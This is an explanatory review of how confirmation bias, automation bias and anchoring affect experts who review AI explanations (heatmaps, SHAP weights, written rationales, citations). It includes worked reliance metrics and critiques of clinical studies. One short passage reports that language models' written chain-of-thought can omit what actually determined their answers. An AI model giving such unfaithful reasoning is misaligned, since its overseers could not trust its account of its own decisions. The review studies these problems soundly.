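# Confirmation Bias and Over-Trust When Experts Review AI Explanations

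## What is an AI explanation, and what does it mean to over-trust one?

An AI explanation is anything shown with an AI system's output to say why the system gave it. Many AI systems that support professional decisions include explanations with their recommendations. A radiologist may see a coloured patch over part of a scan, and a loan officer may see a list of weighted factors. The hope is that professionals will compare the explanation with what they know and notice when the system is wrong. To over-trust an explanation is to accept wrong advice because the explanation sounds right. Whether experts avoid this depends partly on confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, weigh or interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes. They may check an explanation less carefully than they should when it fits their expectations.

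*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) put doctors and medical students in this position. In one case, the AI wrongly advised that a chest X-ray showed alveolar haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the air sacs of the lung. Expert radiologists had still rated the accompanying explanations highly for factual accuracy, and participants who saw an explanation tended to accept the wrong finding. The study mainly recruited people who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, so the case does not show how a task expert (someone trained in the specific task, here a radiologist) would have done.

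### Kinds of explanation and how systems produce them

A heatmap colours the regions of an image that raised the system's score for its answer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues described a widely used method in *Grad-CAM* (2016). An image network passes a picture through many layers, and its last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. To explain the answer "pneumonia", the software works out how much the pneumonia score would change with a small change in each cell of each grid. It averages those values over a grid to get one weight for that grid, adds the grids together according to their weights, and drops whatever is negative, so that only regions that push the score up remain. With y as the score, Aᵏ as the grids and Z as the number of cells in a grid:

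weight of grid k = (1/Z) × sum over cells of ∂y/∂Aᵏ

heatmap = max(0, sum over k of weight × Aᵏ)

The software then stretches the resulting grid to the size of the picture. These grids are coarse, with 14 × 14 cells in Selvaraju and colleagues' example networks and 7 × 7 in Kayser and colleagues' image network. In a 7 × 7 grid, each cell covers about a fiftieth of the X-ray, so a smooth glow over the base of a lung may come from three or four numbers. A heatmap also marks a place without showing which property of that place mattered.

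Factor weights suit systems that work from a table of measurements, such as age and test results. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed the SHAP method, which starts from the model's average prediction before any facts about the case are included. It then adds the facts one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected prediction. The order affects these amounts, so SHAP averages them over every possible order.

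Suppose an invented model of the risk of dying in hospital has a base value of 10%. The patient's lactate level alone raises the risk to 25%, age alone raises it to 14%, and both together raise it to 40%. Adding lactate first attributes 15 percentage points to lactate and 15 to age. Adding age first attributes 4 points to age and 26 to lactate. The averages are 20.5 points for lactate and 9.5 for age, which add up to the 30-point gap between 10% and 40%.

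Real models have more factors, and each added factor doubles the number of combinations, so twenty factors give more than a million. Software therefore estimates the weights, often by assuming that the factors vary independently, though blood test results generally don't. The resulting list of weights can look more exact than it is. LIME, an older method, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour on slight variations of the case being explained.

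Some systems explain by showing typical examples. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked pathology staff to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Beside the AI's own estimate, the screen showed the tumour cell and the non-tumour cell that the model had identified with most confidence. These examples give the pathologist an idea of what the model treats as a tumour cell. They are little help in finding out why the estimate is too high, because they are the cells the model is least likely to have got wrong.

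Written rationales are sentences that justify the output. The system built by Kayser and colleagues chose a finding, then generated a sentence from the image and that finding. It had learned to write such sentences from real radiology reports, which usually remark on location, size, severity and certainty. A system like this will write a radiologist-style justification for whatever finding it chooses, whether or not the finding is correct.

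Large language models can also write out step-by-step reasoning ("chain of thought") before giving an answer. These steps can influence the answer, but experiments have found cases in which the written steps left out what determined it.

Unlike a heatmap, a citation points the reader to a document that exists independently of the model. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant that answers dermatology questions by searching a database of guidelines, textbooks and case reports. If the passages it finds seem insufficient, it rewrites the query and searches again. Its answer links to the passages, so a physician deciding between two forms of the skin disease rosacea, for example, could read the answer and its source side by side. However, Chanda and colleagues point out that an answer can fail to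 reflect its sources even when the citations look relevant.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the model's output. It is plausible if it sounds right to the reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept conflating the two, and argued that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing reason, and takes that reason for the model's own. They suggest that this may be the worst case if the model relied on something else.

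The judge has no direct way to tell whether an explanation matches the model's workings, since anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but testing whether it is faithful takes experiments on the model. One common test is to erase the words or image regions that the explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes. If it stays the same, the explanation was probably wrong about what mattered. A clinician looking at one patient's results on a screen cannot run that test. Even researchers who can run it find only how faithful an explanation is, since any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the computation.

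Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they accept more of the right answers and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the system reached its answers.

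An explanation can also be faithful but look absurd. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of hospital deaths among intensive care patients in which a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death. A doctor who saw that factor listed might conclude that the explanation software was broken. But that factor would be the most useful one on the list, because it shows that the predictions may go wrong if visiting habits change.

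The difference affects how to interpret tests of clinicians' vigilance. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the factor weights behind insulin doses in ten cases and showed them to clinicians without warning. Experts first checked that none of the shuffled lists resembled a plausible but rare clinical picture. This was sensible, but it meant the test could only show whether clinicians react to implausible reasons. An unfaithful reason that sounds plausible would be a harder test, and closer to the danger that Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

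Experts can also compare what the explanation says about the case with the case itself, for example by checking whether there is a shadow where the text puts one. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate this factual correctness on a scale from 1 to 7, and treated it as distinct from faithfulness and plausibility. Expertise should help with this check, but a correct description does not make the diagnosis correct, since the signs that suggest haemorrhage can have another cause. Conversely, in another of their cases the AI correctly identified aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs) but gave poor explanations, and participants did worse than with no explanation.

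### What each bias predicts

Three biases can lead a professional to accept wrong advice, and people often use their names loosely. Confirmation bias depends on what the person already believes. Automation bias means following an automated output instead of checking it oneself, whatever one believed before. It covers errors of omission, where the user misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where the user acts on wrong advice. Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer, whether one's own or the machine's.

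| Bias | If the AI agrees with the user | If the AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | The user accepts, reads the explanation leniently and grows more confident | The user discounts the advice and looks for faults in the explanation |
| Automation bias | The user accepts without checking | The user drops their own view without checking |
| Anchoring on one's own answer | The answer stays where it was | The answer moves towards the advice, but too little |
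| Anchoring on the AI's answer, seen first | The answer stays near the AI's | The answer stays near the AI's, although the user's own reading of the case points elsewhere |

Automation bias and confirmation bias can be told apart when a machine contradicts an expert, because automation bias would lead the expert to defer to the machine, while confirmation bias would lead them to keep their original judgment.

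Agreement is harder to interpret because every row of the table predicts much the same final answer, and so does sound reasoning. Suppose that on yes/no questions a doctor is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, they are right in about 90% of cases (0.56 out of 0.62), so the doctor has good reason to feel more confident. That reason is weaker if the doctor and the AI tend to fail on the same cases. False confirmation occurs when AI advice reinforces a wrong human judgment by being wrong in the same way. A drop in checking would count as bias if the agreement did not justify it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning.

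### Why trust ratings do not measure reliance

Studies often ask users how much they trust a system. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is what a person does with a particular piece of advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option.

Their own experiment suggests that an explanation can change how people use an AI's advice without changing how much they say they trust it. They asked 200 people, recruited through an online platform, to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone answered, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. Half of them also saw the words that LIME had marked as influential. Average trust, measured by questionnaire, was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighted words and 4.40 with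 them. But when participants started wrong and the AI was right, they corrected their answer 38.9% of the time with the highlights and 29.6% without, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05).

Self-reports give a limited indication of how people use AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who described themselves as more reliant on the AI did follow its advice more often (r = 0.425), but this accounts for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. For their use of the AI's explanations, the figure is about 7%. Confirmation bias is a further concern. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn that a user may place high trust in a system because it agrees with them, without ever having assessed its advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically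 impactful?* reports high trust in Grad-CAM heatmaps among 97 surveyed clinicians, but we can therefore learn very little from this about whether they would have caught a misleading heatmap.

### Measuring reliance

To measure reliance, a researcher has to know what the person would have answered alone. In most experiments, participants therefore commit to an answer, then see the advice and answer again. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step design. The evidence has a serious gap for anyone interested in experts, because 20 of the 22 studies tested laypeople or crowd workers. Schemmer and colleagues based two measures on the two-step design.

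- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Ideally, RAIR and RSR would both be 100%. A low RAIR means people reject correct advice (under-reliance), while a low RSR means they accept wrong advice (over-reliance).

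An overall score for appropriate reliance can improve even when people are no better at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often without explanations (40.0%) as with them (37.7%), and the effect of explanations on following the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. Sometimes following right advice and rejecting wrong advice move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples were associated with a higher RAIR than explanations that only highlighted features, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

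Someone who gives way to the AI in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of whether its advice is right, will have a RAIR and an RSR that add up to 100%. In the hotel-review experiment, the group without highlights had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%, a total of 101.5%. People in this group seem to have kept their first answer in about 70% of disagreements whether or not it was right, although Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. With highlights the total was 108%. The 46 physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues did better, with a RAIR of 64.3% and an RSR of 64.6%, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they still gave up their answer about a third of the time, though that figure rests on only 48 decisions.

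For estimates on a scale, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 52%, they have moved 12 points and stopped 8 short of the AI's estimate. The weight they gave the advice is 12/(12 + 8), or 0.6. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The formula doesn't account for who was right. It also ignores direction, so moving from 40% down to 30%, away from the advice, gives 10/(10 + 30), or 0.25, the same weight as moving up to 45%.

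The weight is useful for detecting confirmation bias because the distance between a person's final answer and the AI's can mislead. Confirmation bias requires the weight to rise as the advice gets closer to what the person already thought. A pathologist who gives all advice a weight of 0.6 treats it all alike, but will end 2 points from the AI's estimate after starting 5 points away, and 16 points from it after starting 40 points away. Judged by final distance alone, the pathologist would seem to prefer agreeable advice.

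Accuracy can rise while reliance stays poor. For example, an expert judges 100 cases and is initially right on 70. Among the 30 errors, the AI is right on 20, and the expert adopts 14 of those answers, so RAIR is 70%. Among the 70 correct judgments, the AI is wrong on 15, and the expert keeps only 6 of those judgments, so RSR is 40%. The expert gains 14 correct answers and loses 9, which raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would see the improvement but miss the 9 correct judgments the expert abandoned because of wrong advice.

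The AI on its own would also have scored 75%, since it was right on 55 of the expert's correct cases and 20 of the errors. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if human and AI together beat either one alone, and this pair does not. Quite different users would reach the same accuracy on these 100 cases:

| User | RAIR | RSR | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy |
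|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert above | 70% | 40% | 14 | 9 | 75% |
| Always adopts the AI's answer | 100% | 0% | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Rarely gives way, and only to right advice | 25% | 100% | 5 | 0 | 75% |

In ten of the expert's 25 remaining errors, the expert and the AI were both wrong, and these cases enter neither RAIR nor RSR. Schemmer and colleagues exclude agreement on purpose, because nobody can tell from an unchanged answer whom the person relied on. But if the AI made the same mistake as the expert in those ten cases, they are where false confirmation would occur, so a study of confirmation bias has to count them separately.

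## How could expertise make someone worse at checking an explanation?

When an expert and an AI make the same mistake, nothing on the screen prompts the expert to check again. Several researchers have explained why expertise might make such mistakes harder to catch, mostly by drawing inferences from older research on judgment. The idea that familiar reasons make professionals more confident has come closest to being tested directly, but that test did not measure whether their decisions were right.

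### Familiar reasons may pass too easily

The easiest way to judge an explanation is to ask whether it resembles one's own reasoning. *The XAI alignment problem* (2023) reports that plausibility is the most widespread concept people use to assess AI explanations. An expert would judge plausibility by checking whether the explanation mentions a sign they know usually supports the diagnosis. If it does, they may accept the advice without checking whether this patient has that sign. Students know fewer signs, so fewer explanations will look familiar to them.

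Reasoning can be coherent and still useless. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, about the stars but whose predictions bear no relation to reality. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* makes a similar point about heatmaps, which can highlight surgical staples or pen marks that happened to accompany disease in the training data. A doctor may well notice a highlighted staple, but the review argues that an unreliable heatmap is more dangerous when it happens to agree with clinical intuition.

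A researcher could test this by showing experts the same case with the same wrong advice and varying only whether the reason given was a textbook one. If experts rejected the advice equally often, that would be evidence against this account. The shuffled insulin explanations described earlier covered only half of this comparison, because all of them looked odd.

### Explanations that match the user's own theory

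Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, give a more precise account of how explanations can reinforce what users already believe. An algorithm draws on statistical links among many factors, but a method such as SHAP picks out a few and presents them as "because X, therefore Y", which reads like a statement about causes. Users compare this with their own theory of what causes the outcome, which usually has fewer factors, and take any overlap as support for their theory.

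The explanation describes the algorithm, but users take it to describe the world. "Aged over 56" on the list means that age raised the algorithm's estimate of someone's risk of long-term unemployment, not that age causes such unemployment. A factor can also drop down the list when developers add another that is closely correlated with it, so whether users find the cause they favour near the top depends partly on what else the developers included.

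Wan and colleagues tested the idea at a public employment agency in a European country between October 2019 and June 2020. When someone registered as unemployed, a counsellor saw the algorithm's rating of that person's risk of long-term unemployment (low, medium or high). In three job centres, counsellors also saw the six factors that SHAP ranked highest, while in three others they saw only the rating. The counsellor kept or overrode the rating, then scored their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5.

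Nobody asked the counsellors what they believed. Wan and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to the final assessments and treated the seven factors that best predicted them as the counsellors' theory. These included age, past long-term unemployment and receipt of a social integration subsidy. They then compared cases in which at least four of SHAP's six factors were on that list with cases in which none were. Their regression implies these average confidence scores:

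| Overlap with the counsellors' theory | SHAP factors not shown | SHAP factors shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 | 3.63 |
| Four or more factors | 3.73 | 3.77 |

Confidence was 0.14 lower in the overlapping cases than in those with no overlap when the explanation was hidden, and 0.14 higher when it was shown. The difference of 0.28 was statistically significant (p < 0.01), and Wan and colleagues interpret it as confirmation bias. But matching explanations raised confidence only slightly, from 3.73 to 3.77. Most of the effect came from explanations with no overlap, which lowered confidence from 3.88 to 3.63. Becoming less sure when the reasons look strange may be sensible caution. The effect also shrank to 0.03 when the comparison group included cases with one or two overlapping factors.

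The estimate of what counsellors believed is shaky too, because it comes from decisions they made after seeing the AI's rating. For example, the subsidy was the strongest predictor of a final "high" rating, yet in a second model it was among the factors that led counsellors to lower the algorithm's rating. Perhaps they thought the algorithm gave it too much weight. If so, a counsellor who saw the subsidy on the list and confidently lowered the rating had checked the explanation and found a fault in it.

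The experiment also covered only six job centres, and Wan and colleagues calculated statistical significance from individual assessments, which may overstate how certain the result is. They argue that differences between centres are unlikely to explain the effect, because it grew with the contrast in overlap. That is reasonable evidence that professionals read explanations through their existing beliefs. The experiment didn't compare experienced counsellors with new ones, so it doesn't show whether expertise strengthens the effect.

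### Experts may supply the meaning of a vague heatmap

A heatmap gives clinicians less to compare with their own reasoning than a list of factors does, so they have to decide for themselves what in the coloured region mattered. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam raised this problem in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). The obvious choice for clinicians is whatever they would have looked at themselves. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes the result as a tendency to interpret explanations positively even when the AI is inaccurate.

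According to a report from NIST, the US standards institute, people form a detailed mental record of a model's output and, in parallel, use their background knowledge to form a "gist" of what it means. Radiologists have more background knowledge to draw on than laypeople. A layperson sees a glow at the base of the lung as just a glow, but a radiologist might take it to mean "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) and then credit the system with having recognised consolidation.

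*Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* cites findings that many heatmap methods produce maps that don't depend on what the model has learned, and often just trace edges. Dermatologists often treat features at the border of a lesion as signs of melanoma, so an edge-tracing map could look as if the model had examined the border. But most of the five methods in that study failed to pick out the borders at all, and only Grad-CAM did this well.

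Ghassemi still sees a use for explanations. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on one of her talks, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. An auditor can look for patterns across many cases instead of having to interpret one map for one patient, as a clinician does.

Non-experts also read too much into explanations. In experiments by Fong (2023), groups of 50 online workers found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Fong calls this confirmation bias, but the workers may not have had a prior view to confirm, so automation bias may be a better name.

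Expertise would make someone worse at checking an explanation only if experts read more into the same map than novices do. A researcher could test this by showing both groups maps from a model with scrambled weights and asking what the model had detected. If the experts were quicker to call the maps meaningless, that would be evidence against Ghassemi and colleagues' argument as a claim about expertise, though the argument could still hold for people in general.

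### Deciding before reading the explanation

Doctors call it "premature closure" when someone settles on a diagnosis and stops looking for alternatives. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) explain how skilled people could come to do this. Kahneman had mostly studied errors of intuition and Klein its successes, but they agreed on most points, including the definition of intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer.

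Usually a single answer comes to mind, and people often don't make the effort to check it. Kahneman and Klein add that confidence often depends on how coherent the information is, whatever its quality, so weak, redundant evidence can make people overconfident. Suppose a radiologist recognises pneumonia within a second and then reads an AI rationale listing the usual signs of pneumonia. The rationale may contain nothing new, but it makes the case for pneumonia more coherent, and the radiologist reads it as a justification for a decision already made.

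That last step is an inference, since Kahneman and Klein were not writing about AI explanations. Their article also describes experts who decide fast and still check their decisions. Klein found that fire commanders usually considered only one option. They imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it if they foresaw a problem.

Brams and colleagues (2019) list efficient search and selective attention among the proposed features of expert gaze, so a short look at an image could reflect either premature closure or skill. Timing how long experts look can't distinguish the two. A better test would use an explanation that visibly contradicts the image. If experts who had already committed to a diagnosis caught the contradiction as often as those who had not, premature closure would not be the problem.

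### Dismissing contrary advice

An expert who is sure of their answer may take an AI's disagreement as a sign that the AI is wrong and read its explanation only for faults. They are then likely to rely on the AI too little.

Professionals are often skilled at some parts of their work but not others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and describe it as one source of misplaced confidence. An auditor may be good at assessing accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Success at the first task can build confidence that carries over to the second.

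*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a trial at Copenhagen's emergency dispatch centre in which software monitored calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. The software detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. Yet dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those who worked without them, and they seem to have largely disregarded the alerts. Hildt notes that no study has investigated why. Lack of trust, poor training and frequent false alarms are possible reasons. The alerts also came without explanations, and Hildt thinks this may have contributed. It also means the trial can't show how dispatchers would have read an explanation.

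Experts can also be right to dismiss advice. Suppose an expert answers yes/no questions correctly 95% of the time and the AI 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the expert is right in about 77% of cases (0.1425 out of 0.185), and should usually keep their answer unless the explanation points to something they missed. Evidence of harmful overconfidence must show that experts reject correct advice more often than their own record justifies. If the most confident experts switched as readily as the others when the AI was right, confidence would not be the cause.

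### Believing oneself immune

Dror studies bias among forensic experts, such as fingerprint examiners. Dror (2020), in *Cognitive and Human Factors in Expert Decision Making*, lists six fallacies about bias:

- It is an ethical issue.
- It affects only "bad apples".
- Experts are impartial and immune.
- Technology eliminates it.
- Other people are biased but I am not (the "blind spot").
- I can overcome it by willpower (the "illusion of control").

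In Bond Solon's interview *Cognitive bias in forensic science*, Dror describes bias as unintentional and outside awareness. Conscientious experts who look for it in their own thinking will therefore probably not find it. Kahneman and Klein similarly report that, in anchoring, people confidently deny that the first number they saw affected their estimate, even when it did.

Experts who believe they are immune to bias have little reason to record their own reading before opening the AI's, or to ask a colleague for an independent one. The belief that technology eliminates bias could make this worse, because a heatmap looks like a reading from an instrument. Applying these fallacies to AI explanations is again an inference. The fallacies also explain why experts might neglect safeguards better than why they would misread an explanation. If experts who admitted they could be biased accepted just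 as many wrong explanations, correcting the belief in immunity would achieve little.

### The case that expertise helps

A reviewer must be able to read a case to check an explanation against it. A novice has to trust a written rationale's description of an X-ray. Even a heatmap that marks the right place is more useful to someone who knows what should be there. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends the use of explanations in medicine against critics who doubt their reliability.

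Kahneman and Klein say that the ability to notice when a situation is unusual is a mark of real expertise. Some physicians, for example, realise that a case fits no familiar category and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Their article also describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't say at first how they did it, but interviews uncovered a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature. A nurse like this could reject a reassuring AI output even if every factor it listed was normal, because the nurse had noticed a warning sign that wasn't listed.

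Experience can also remove some biases. Collins, in *Expertise and bias*, describes an experiment in which people valued bundles of baseball cards. Non-experts who saw only one bundle put a higher value on ten cards than on the same ten plus three inferior ones. Professional card dealers did not make this mistake. But this protection may not extend beyond the expert's own field. Collins also describes medical experts who, like students, let sunk costs influence them in non-medical scenarios.

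### Can experts learn to judge AI explanations?

It matters whether checking an explanation falls within a doctor's expertise. Kahneman and Klein argue that intuition is reliable only when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and people have had enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn them. They consider medicine fairly regular, but the future prices of individual stocks close to unpredictable.

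Comparing an explanation with an X-ray mostly uses a skill that radiologists already have. Using an explanation to tell whether the AI is wrong is a different skill, and the cues for it may be poor. If a heatmap traces the edges in an image regardless of what the model has learned, practice won't help anyone detect errors from it. Cues may also differ between systems. Hildt describes a project that trained three image networks to classify brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. LIME marked partly different brain regions for each network. A clinician who had learned what a suspicious explanation looked like for one network might have to relearn this for another.

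Lack of feedback is a bigger problem. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and a radiologist eventually learns the true diagnosis in one case out of ten. After 1,000 cases, the radiologist will have seen about 50 AI errors and found out about five of them. In those five cases, the radiologist learns that the answer was wrong but not whether the explanation was faithful.

Feedback can also mislead experts. Kahneman and Klein call settings where people learn the wrong lessons from feedback "wicked environments". They describe an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the infection and made his hunches come true. Something similar could happen if a radiologist accepts a wrong AI finding and enters it in the patient's record. Later doctors may treat the finding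 as established, and the radiologist may then take the record as proof that they and the AI were right.

### One mole, two predictions

The two accounts make different predictions in a hypothetical case. A dermatologist examines a photograph of a mole, and the AI classifies it as melanoma and shows a heatmap highlighting the border. Irregular borders can suggest melanoma, so the reason is familiar. The predictions depend on what the dermatologist thought first and on whether the border really is irregular.

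| First view | AI advice and the actual border | If expertise weakens the check | If expertise supports the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (wrong) | Melanoma (wrong); the border is smooth | Reads the glow as an irregular border and grows more confident | Looks at the border, sees that it is smooth and reconsiders |
| Harmless (right) | Melanoma (wrong); the border is smooth | Keeps the answer out of confidence, or gives way to a familiar reason | Keeps the answer because the border is smooth |
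| Harmless (wrong) | Melanoma (right); the border is irregular in one place | Dismisses the advice | Looks at that place and changes the answer |

When a dermatologist starts out right and stays right, we learn little about how they checked the explanation, because overconfidence and careful checking can lead to the same decision. The difference is clearest when the dermatologist and the AI make the same mistake, or when the AI is right and the dermatologist is wrong.

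A dermatologist's higher overall accuracy can hide weak checking. Suppose a dermatologist is initially wrong on 10 of 100 moles and a trainee on 30, and the AI repeats all their mistakes. The dermatologist then catches 2 of the 10 mistakes, and the trainee catches 12 of the 30. The dermatologist finishes with 8 errors and the trainee with 18, although the trainee caught twice the share of shared mistakes. This doesn't prove that the trainee is better at checking, because the moles a dermatologist gets wrong are probably harder. A fair comparison would use moles that both of them initially got wrong.

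## Do experts favour AI advice and explanations that agree with them?

An expert who grows more confident when an AI agrees with them may be reasoning well. To show confirmation bias, a researcher has to work out how much weight the agreement deserves and then show that experts give it more. Several studies report confirmation bias among professionals, but most of their findings would also be expected if those professionals were sensibly treating a second opinion as evidence.

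### What agreement is worth

As in the earlier example, suppose that a doctor and an AI answer yes/no questions and their errors are unrelated, but that each is now right 80% of the time. They will both be right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They will therefore agree on 68% of questions, and when they agree, they will be right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68).

In practice, the doctor's and the AI's errors probably overlap. A blurred scan can mislead both, and an AI trained on doctors' diagnoses may have learned some of their mistakes. Suppose each is still right 80% of the time, with both right on 72% of questions and both wrong on 12%. When they agree, they are right only 86% of the time (0.72 out of 0.84). In the extreme case, the AI makes exactly the same errors as the doctor, and its agreement is no evidence that the doctor is right.

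| | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Disagree | 32% | 16% | 0% |
| Right when they agree | 94% | 86% | 80% |

The AI is equally accurate in all three columns, so the doctor can't judge from its accuracy how much weight its agreement deserves. That requires measuring how often the two are wrong on the same cases. The doctor may even draw the wrong conclusion from experience, because the AI whose errors overlap with theirs agrees more often (84% of the time instead of 68%) and may therefore seem more reliable. An experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, is consistent with this. People agreed more with an AI that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate AI whose errors were unlike a person's.

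A doctor would show bias by treating an answer the AI agrees with as 94% likely to be right when it is only 86% likely. Keeping one's own answer when the AI disagrees is harder to call a bias. If the doctor and the AI are each right 80% of the time, each is right in half of their disagreements. A doctor who always keeps their own answer will therefore be as accurate as they would be without the AI.

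### The pathology experiment

Rosbach and colleagues designed their pathology experiment to detect false confirmation. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathologists in training and one other member of pathology staff, and 15 of them had more than 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate shown. Genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour DNA, so if a pathologist overestimates the share of tumour cells, the test may miss a mutation that would have guided treatment.

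The AI's errors were real. Rosbach and colleagues had trained it on one of the three image collections they used, and it was accurate on about half of the images but made substantial errors on the others. Everyone saw the AI's two example cells as an explanation, and could also switch on coloured dots marking every cell it had detected. For half of the images in each round, a ten-second countdown ran at the top of the screen, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds.

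The main analysis covered 216 of the 560 estimates that participants made with the AI. In these cases, the final estimate was off by more than five percentage points, and the participant's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. Rosbach and colleagues found that for every 10 extra percentage points between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was about 6 points further from the AI's (slope 0.61, p < 0.001).

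They recognised that people who gave all advice the same weight could produce such a slope, so they added a second analysis. It covered cases in which the first and final estimates were both off by more than five points. They divided these into cases where the AI's estimate lay within 15 points of the participant's first estimate and cases where it lay further away. For each group, they then fitted a formula that predicted the final estimate from the other two:

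final estimate = constant + a × own first estimate + b × AI's estimate

| | AI close to first estimate (78 cases) | AI far from first estimate (139 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own first estimate (a) | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate (b) | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Participants seemed to rely on the AI when it nearly agreed with them and on their own judgement when it did not. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that AI advice triggers confirmation bias. They had expected time pressure to make the bias worse, but the slope fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it. Participants also moved further towards the AI's advice under time pressure, with the average weight of advice rising from 0.49 to 0.55. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias takes over when people are in a hurry.

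### A fixed weight would look much the same

The slope of 0.61 is about what we would see if participants had no preference for agreeable advice. As in the earlier example of a fixed weight, someone who treats all advice alike still finishes closer to the AI after starting closer to it. A weight of 0.39 leaves 61% of any gap, and so produces this slope. In symbols, with w as the weight on advice:

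final − AI = (1 − w) × (first − AI)

Rosbach and colleagues seem to have reversed a sign. They define one distance as the final estimate minus the AI's, and the other as the AI's estimate minus the first one. With those definitions, a fixed weight would give a slope of −0.61. A slope of +0.61 would mean that participants overshot the advice, so that someone who started at 40% and saw an AI estimate of 60% would finish at about 72%. That doesn't fit the weights in their second analysis. They probably subtracted one pair in the opposite order, which would change the slope's sign but not its size.

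In the abstract of the version published at CHI 2025, a conference on human-computer interaction, Rosbach and colleagues still describe the coefficient as positive. They also state their conclusion more firmly, writing that AI integration "fuels" confirmation bias, whereas they wrote "may fuel" in the earlier version. Both versions describe the same 28 participants.

A later paper, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), provides a check on the fixed-weight explanation. It fitted the same kind of formula to all 560 estimates, whether they ended up right or wrong, without sorting them by whether the AI agreed. The estimates appear to come from the same experiment, since the participants, images and design match. The resulting weights imply the slopes in the third column below, which are close to those that Rosbach and colleagues had taken as evidence of confirmation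 bias.

| | Weight on the AI, all estimates | Slope that a fixed weight would produce | Slope reported for shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| No time pressure | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
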